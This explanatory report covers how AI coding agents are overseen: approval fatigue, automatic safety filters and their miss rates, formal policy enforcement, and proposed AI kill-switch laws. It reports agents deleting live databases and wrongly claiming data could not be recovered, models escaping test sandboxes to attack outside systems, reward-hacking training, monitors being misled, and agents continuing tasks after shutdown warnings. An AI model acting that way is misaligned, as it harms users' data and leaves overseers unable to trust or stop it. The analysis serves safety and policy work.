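Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the decline in attention that Mackworth found in his clock watchers, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers had no data of their own at risk, so real users may do better. Even if real users are several times more careful, an approval step that stopped one dangerous command in seven in testing is a weak safeguard.

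Users are more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those rejections must concern taste rather than danger, but users can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a single command in the middle of a long task often means little without its context. Experienced users already seem to have shifted from approving individual actions (being "in the loop") towards monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop"). They approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This form of oversight works only if they notice when the agent goes wrong.

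### What changed when automatic checks took over

The simplest way to reduce approval requests is to make more of an agent's actions harmless, for example by running it in a sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut requests by 84% in the company's internal use.

The remaining actions go to a second language model, which acts as a learned safety filter. Anthropic's filter receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow a bad command, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which may contain planted instructions. A fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first has blocked.

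| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Engineers faced the same trade-off between nuisance and protection with the F-16's ground-collision system. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

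Even a 0.4% false alarm rate matters, because harmless actions are so common. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, the filter would block 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones out of every 100,000. Claude Code therefore does not halt at each block. It gives the agent the reason, and the agent can look for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns control to the user, or ends the program if no user is present. Handing over to a person is sensible when an agent is struggling, but users approve 97% of the requests they review.

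OpenAI's figures for Codex follow a similar pattern. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the automatic reviewer checked the other 720. It refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. In tests on invented cases of overstepping, the reviewer refused 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers had misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it cannot protect against a model that deliberately hides its intent, partly because it does not monitor what happens inside the sandbox.

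It is harder to establish whether the checks reduce actual harm. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But a language model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran a more controlled comparison for Anthropic, using instructions planted in material the agents would read. None of these attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic check, but only 0.09% succeeded without any approval step, so the check could add little to the models' own resistance. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. That is better evidence that a filter helps, although a competitor paid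 for the test and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

### Formal rules for commands

A learned filter can always make a mistake, so researchers have also tried to restrain agents with exact rules. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced an early language for users to write limits that a program enforces while the agent runs. Later systems added memory, because a command can be safe at one time and harmful at another.

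In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a harmless status report to a public website. It then copies a confidential inventory into the report file and runs the same upload command again. A rule that considers each command separately must allow both uploads or neither.

Tether, which comes mainly from Google DeepMind, gives every file a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", and keeps the labels up to date. Copying a file copies its label, so the report becomes sensitive and the program blocks the second upload. Tether also keeps a label for the agent itself, to cover information it has read and might repeat. If sensitive ranks above public, the two main rules are:

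agent's label ← max(agent's label, label of the file it reads)

file's label ← max(file's label, agent's label) when the agent writes to it

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does there, and holds back any messages to the outside world. If everything the command did complies with the policy, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both. Unlike a shield, Tether therefore mostly does not have to predict what an action will do. In this respect, software is easier to restrain than a chemical plant, because nobody can test a valve movement in a disposable copy of the plant.

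Sistla and colleagues tested one policy on two sets of recorded coding tasks, with 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs in total. Tether blocked every attack within its scope, and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. Even if all 344 attacks had been in scope, blocking them all would rule out only miss rates above about 0.9%, with 95% confidence.

Tether's lost usefulness is measured per run and the 0.4% for Anthropic's filter per action, which makes Tether's loss look greater in comparison. If a run contained 50 checked actions, a 0.4% error rate would interrupt about 18% of runs. Tether's errors come mostly from caution. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that information passed between them, even if none did.

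The attacks outside Tether's scope matter more than the perfect score. Some involve databases or background programs that Tether cannot trace but can detect and block entirely. Others break no rule about the flow of information. For example, an agent could plant a subtle error in the code it was asked to write, and file labels would not reveal it. Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal rule could stop such attacks without making the agent much less useful.

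They can also prove properties of a policy mathematically, for instance that it never permits network access after the agent reads a sensitive file. The proof assumes that Tether correctly identifies what each command did, which they tested but did not prove, and that somebody labelled the right files as sensitive. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from recorded attacks, finding that the value of formal checks depends as much on what the records contain as on what the rules can express.

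Other systems restrict the order of actions. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language that permits an action only if the whole sequence so far could be the start of an approved one. A policy could require an agent to look up an invoice before paying it, and to pay the amount shown. Sapien's rules can call on a language model for conditions that no formula captures, but this brings back the risk of error. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends such rules to groups of agents, where the actions permitted to one agent may depend on what another has done.

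Mondl and Maisel (2026) argue in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that writing rules for agents by hand does not scale, and use a language model to translate written policies into formal rules. On a medical test set, these rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. Any harm that the written policy omits will also be missing from the formal rules.

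### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but it evidently did not block the agent's commands. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

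News reports repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked". A language model's account of its own mistake is generated like the rest of its output, and this agent had just been wrong about the recovery. Replit's fixes are better evidence of the cause. The company introduced automatic separation between development and live databases, improved its recovery tools and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation enforces a limit that had previously depended on the agent following an instruction.

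In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Tom's Hardware, the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage.

Nine seconds is too short for a person to notice the problem and press stop, so only safeguards that needed no human reaction could have helped. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), the hosting company Railway's account of the incident, reports that the agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found a stored access key and used it to delete the database. The key gave access to the customer's whole account, although Railway also offered keys with narrower access. Deletions made on Railway's website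 took effect only after 48 hours, but a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect immediately.

The backups had only seemed to be gone, and Railway recovered the data. It then extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs. A rule like Tether's might also have prevented the deletion by blocking network access once the agent had read the key, but only if somebody had labelled the key's file as sensitive.

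Both cases became public because the customers complained on social media. They show how particular restraints failed, but not how often agents delete data, because nobody publishes how many similar tasks ended well or how many losses customers did not disclose.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated environment during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. For the tests, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that its public models have.

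OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. Attempts to cheat, such as searching for hidden files and test code, had become more common during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the main model involved. Training had rewarded some of these attempts. The test also included problems that may have had no solution. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and agents stuck on such tasks tried increasingly risky approaches instead of giving up. Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the model, delayed some training and tightened its isolation and monitoring.

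The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models reached the internet without breaking out of their environment, because an outside tester had left it connected by mistake. Their instructions stated that they had no connection.

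Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also blames the models, saying they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task and may have explained away signs that the systems were real. Anthropic now asks testers to check the isolation before every test and to replace "you do not have internet access" with "you should not access the internet", which still applies if the isolation fails.

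Anthropic also tested whether rewarded cheating could cause such behaviour by deliberately training a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulated incidents, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The model before this training and several of the company's public models did not behave as badly. The trained model had learned from reward to look for gaps, as the Road Runner agent did when it learned to get past its Blocker.

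In the same way, a model could learn during training to evade a monitor. Anthropic says it adapted its training monitor to avoid this incentive. This is a practical version of the interruption problem that Orseau and Armstrong studied.

In some experiments, models have also continued a task after being told that doing so would trigger their shutdown. Thorstad doubts that this is strong evidence of resistance, because clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers. Closing an agent's program or cancelling its credentials works without the model's cooperation, provided that the agent has not gained control of the systems that carry out the stop. In OpenAI's incident, agents did gain administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure.

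Somebody also has to know that a stop is needed. PBS reports that the earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April. The company found it in July, when it reviewed the records.

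## Shutdown rules: trading halts, human-oversight law and AI kill-switch bills

Stockbrokers have been legally required to control automated programs for much longer than AI companies have. US regulators adopted their main rule on automated access to stock markets in 2010. Less than two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading.

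### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router was hand-written software, not a learned policy. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the router's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

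In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on, so the function started running again when the market opened on 1 August. It could not register when a customer's order had been filled, because engineers had moved the counter that tracked this in 2005 and had not retested the function. The server therefore kept sending small orders for customer orders it had already filled. The router made four million trades from 212 customer orders.

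From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Senior staff then noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring program did not sound an alarm or display the limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

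Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router almost at once.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. They did not need to know what was wrong to disconnect the router. Elsewhere in the firm, Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some trading strategies when their losses passed a limit.

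### What trading rules demand, and how they have performed

The US market-access rule requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size. Brokers must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. Like the action constraints on a cooling plant, these limits work regardless of how the program chooses its orders. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, a check that would work equally well on an opaque policy.

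Since January 2018, EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has explicitly required firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange. Firms must also limit the price, size and number of their orders, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so the switch could have stopped Knight's positions from growing but not removed them.

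Most of the public evidence on these controls comes from cases in which they failed. The US rule had already taken effect when Knight's router malfunctioned. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied, without considering what would happen if the router failed. In the required certificate, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Ten months before the malfunction, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send bad orders.

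In a later case, controls partly worked. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss them without scrolling through the list, and they stopped none of the order. Neither case shows how many errors the limits catch on ordinary days.

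### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires that people who use high-risk AI systems be able to stop them. The Act classifies some systems as high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or acting as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

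The company that provides such a system must design it so that a person can understand its limitations, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. That person must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe state matters because cutting the power can itself be dangerous, as it is for a walking robot. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

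Many of the systems with the best-documented restraints fall outside these rules. A coding agent is not high-risk unless someone uses it for one of the listed purposes, and a controller that only saves energy in a building's cooling plant probably isn't high-risk either. Cars and aircraft come under separate safety laws.

Article 14 also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. But it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch, and Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

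The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. There is therefore no record yet of how well Article 14 works.

### California's proposals

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. According to a California Assembly analysis, a later bill, SB 53, called only for developers to disclose whether they had this ability.

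Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that revived parts of the vetoed bill, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order followed a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems. It asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers, including a former White House science adviser and a professor who works on AI alignment.

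The state published its recommendations two months later in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would have to prepare containment procedures, which would be verified, and state officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that officials could use this power when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

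None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

### The federal bills

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The bill applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expects few companies to reach that threshold.

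These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, suspend particular accounts, cut off all users and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate, and one of the following must already have happened:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
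- It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The triggers range in severity from ten deaths to behavior that nobody intended. Many coding agents have behaved in unintended ways, and because this fourth trigger has no minimum level of harm, only the proportionality requirement would stop the Secretary from treating a minor lapse as grounds for a shutdown.

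The bill's text is also narrower than its sponsors' description. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the text, a dangerous model could keep running if it had not yet done any of the four things.

The triggers also exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test, and OpenAI disclosed the attack in the week the bill was introduced. This attack drew more attention to the bill than any other incident, but it might not have met the bill's triggers. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped, but the text leaves this unclear.

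After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the maximum fine would be about 15 times that amount.

Other federal proposals are less specific. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for controlling agents, and a third House bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, followed on 24 September (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The article criticises both this wording and California's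 term "emergency" for leaving officials to decide under pressure what counts.

### The British refusal

The UK government has rejected calls for a kill switch, TechRadar's Craig Hale (2026) reported in September. The headline quoted the objection that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". Britain could block access to a foreign model or close a data centre on its territory, but it could not order an American company to switch off servers in Texas. The objection is therefore stronger against a switch meant to prevent a global catastrophe than against one meant to stop a faulty agent in a British hospital.

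### Where a stop can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that there are many possible switches and that the organisation able to use one may not be the model's developer. A stop can be narrow or broad at each level. The paper gives examples for hardware and networks, and the same distinction applies to accounts and applications.

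| Level | Who controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or data centre | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the whole site | Every customer with work running there |
| Network | Internet and cloud companies | Block one address | Cut connections between many addresses | Everyone who shares those connections |
| Account | The company hosting the model | Suspend one user | Withdraw the model from everyone | All the model's users |
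| Application | The maker of the tool | Disable one function | Disable the whole tool | All the tool's users |

Disconnecting individual chips may not stop an AI agent. Companies usually run many copies of a model, each spread over several chips and answering many people at once. Disconnecting one chip could interrupt dozens of unrelated users, while the agent's next request goes to another copy. Suspending the agent's account affects fewer people and is more likely to work, provided the company knows which account the agent is using.

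Feldgoise and colleagues argue that different incidents need different shutdown measures. A criminal misusing a commercial model is fairly easy to cut off through an account or an address. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, stopping it may take several broader measures by different organisations. Before giving an order, officials would have to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to confirm that it worked.

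In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working if none arrived. This shutdown would not depend on finding the right account. An emergency stop can be wired on the same principle, so that a broken wire halts the machine.

The difficulty is false alarms. A chip would need about 526,000 messages a year. If one in a million failed to arrive, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 53,000 unnecessary halts a year. Letting chips miss several messages before stopping would prevent most of these, but a long network failure or an attacker who blocked the signal could still shut down a whole region.

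### Why companies might not build or use a switch voluntarily

The best argument for a legal requirement is that companies have reasons not to shut their systems down. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial". But he doubts that a company would use one, because a shutdown costs it money and helps its competitors. A law can weaken both reasons by making it more expensive to keep a system running and by holding competitors to the same rule.

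The other reason is preparation. Lieu argues that no option currently exists between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". Knight's engineers had to invent a procedure mid-failure and made things worse. Under the bill, the Secretary would therefore have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version. According to TechTarget, some customers have already begun to ask AI vendors for similar provisions in their contracts.

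This argument is stronger for requiring companies to have a switch than for letting officials operate it. The PocketOS database disappeared in nine seconds, and Knight's trading lasted 45 minutes. A cabinet secretary who must first consult two other officials could hardly act that quickly. Government orders could help only in incidents lasting hours or days, such as an agent moving through other organisations' networks. Even then, the bill gives a company 15 days to report the incident.

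### Services that cannot simply stop

A broad AI shutdown could do more harm than the incident it ends. McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. Operators at the ENEOS chemical plant can return to conventional control whenever they choose because the company kept that system working, but a hospital or electricity company that had replaced its old procedures with an AI model would have no fallback.

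The House bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and lists switching to a backup system as a possible measure. But the bill places its duties on the AI company, while the backup belongs to the customer. Customers would have to maintain the backup and practise using it at their own expense, for a shutdown that may never happen.

### Misuse of the power

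A government could also use a shutdown order to punish a company or silence a service it dislikes. Under the House bill, the Secretary does not need a court's permission, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. A wrongly targeted company could therefore lose its service for a week before its request was decided, although it could also go to a federal appeals court.

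The bill requires a report to Congress on each order, but it exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws. This exemption protects trade secrets and details that attackers could exploit, though it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified. Requiring a judge to confirm each order within a few days would reduce the risk of abuse without delaying the initial stop.

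### Copies beyond the company's reach

An order to a company covers only the systems the company controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says a model could also copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch, and reports that models have been caught trying all three. Vermeer calls a worldwide stop "an almost impossible thing to do", though he believes local measures would have been enough for the incidents so far.

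A more ordinary problem is that an agent can start programs on other computers even when the model stays on its developer's servers. These programs keep running after the model stops, just as canceling Knight's remaining orders would not have undone its completed trades. To end the incident, the owners of those computers have to find and stop the programs. The German broadcaster DW notes that the House bill would in any case depend on the cooperation of private companies.

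### A switch that nobody has tested

A legal requirement can also create false confidence, as it did at Knight, where staff had reviewed the firm's controls and found them satisfactory. Bureau of AI uses the term "paper control" for a shutdown order that nobody can carry out or whose effects on other systems nobody has mapped. California's recommendations would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. The House bill provides for an inspection after a shutdown order but does not itself require a rehearsal beforehand.

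Narrow stops are much easier to rehearse than full shutdowns. A company could suspend 300 test accounts in an afternoon and, if every attempt worked, be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Monthly shutdowns of a model that millions of people use would take 25 years to provide the same evidence, and customers would not put up with them.
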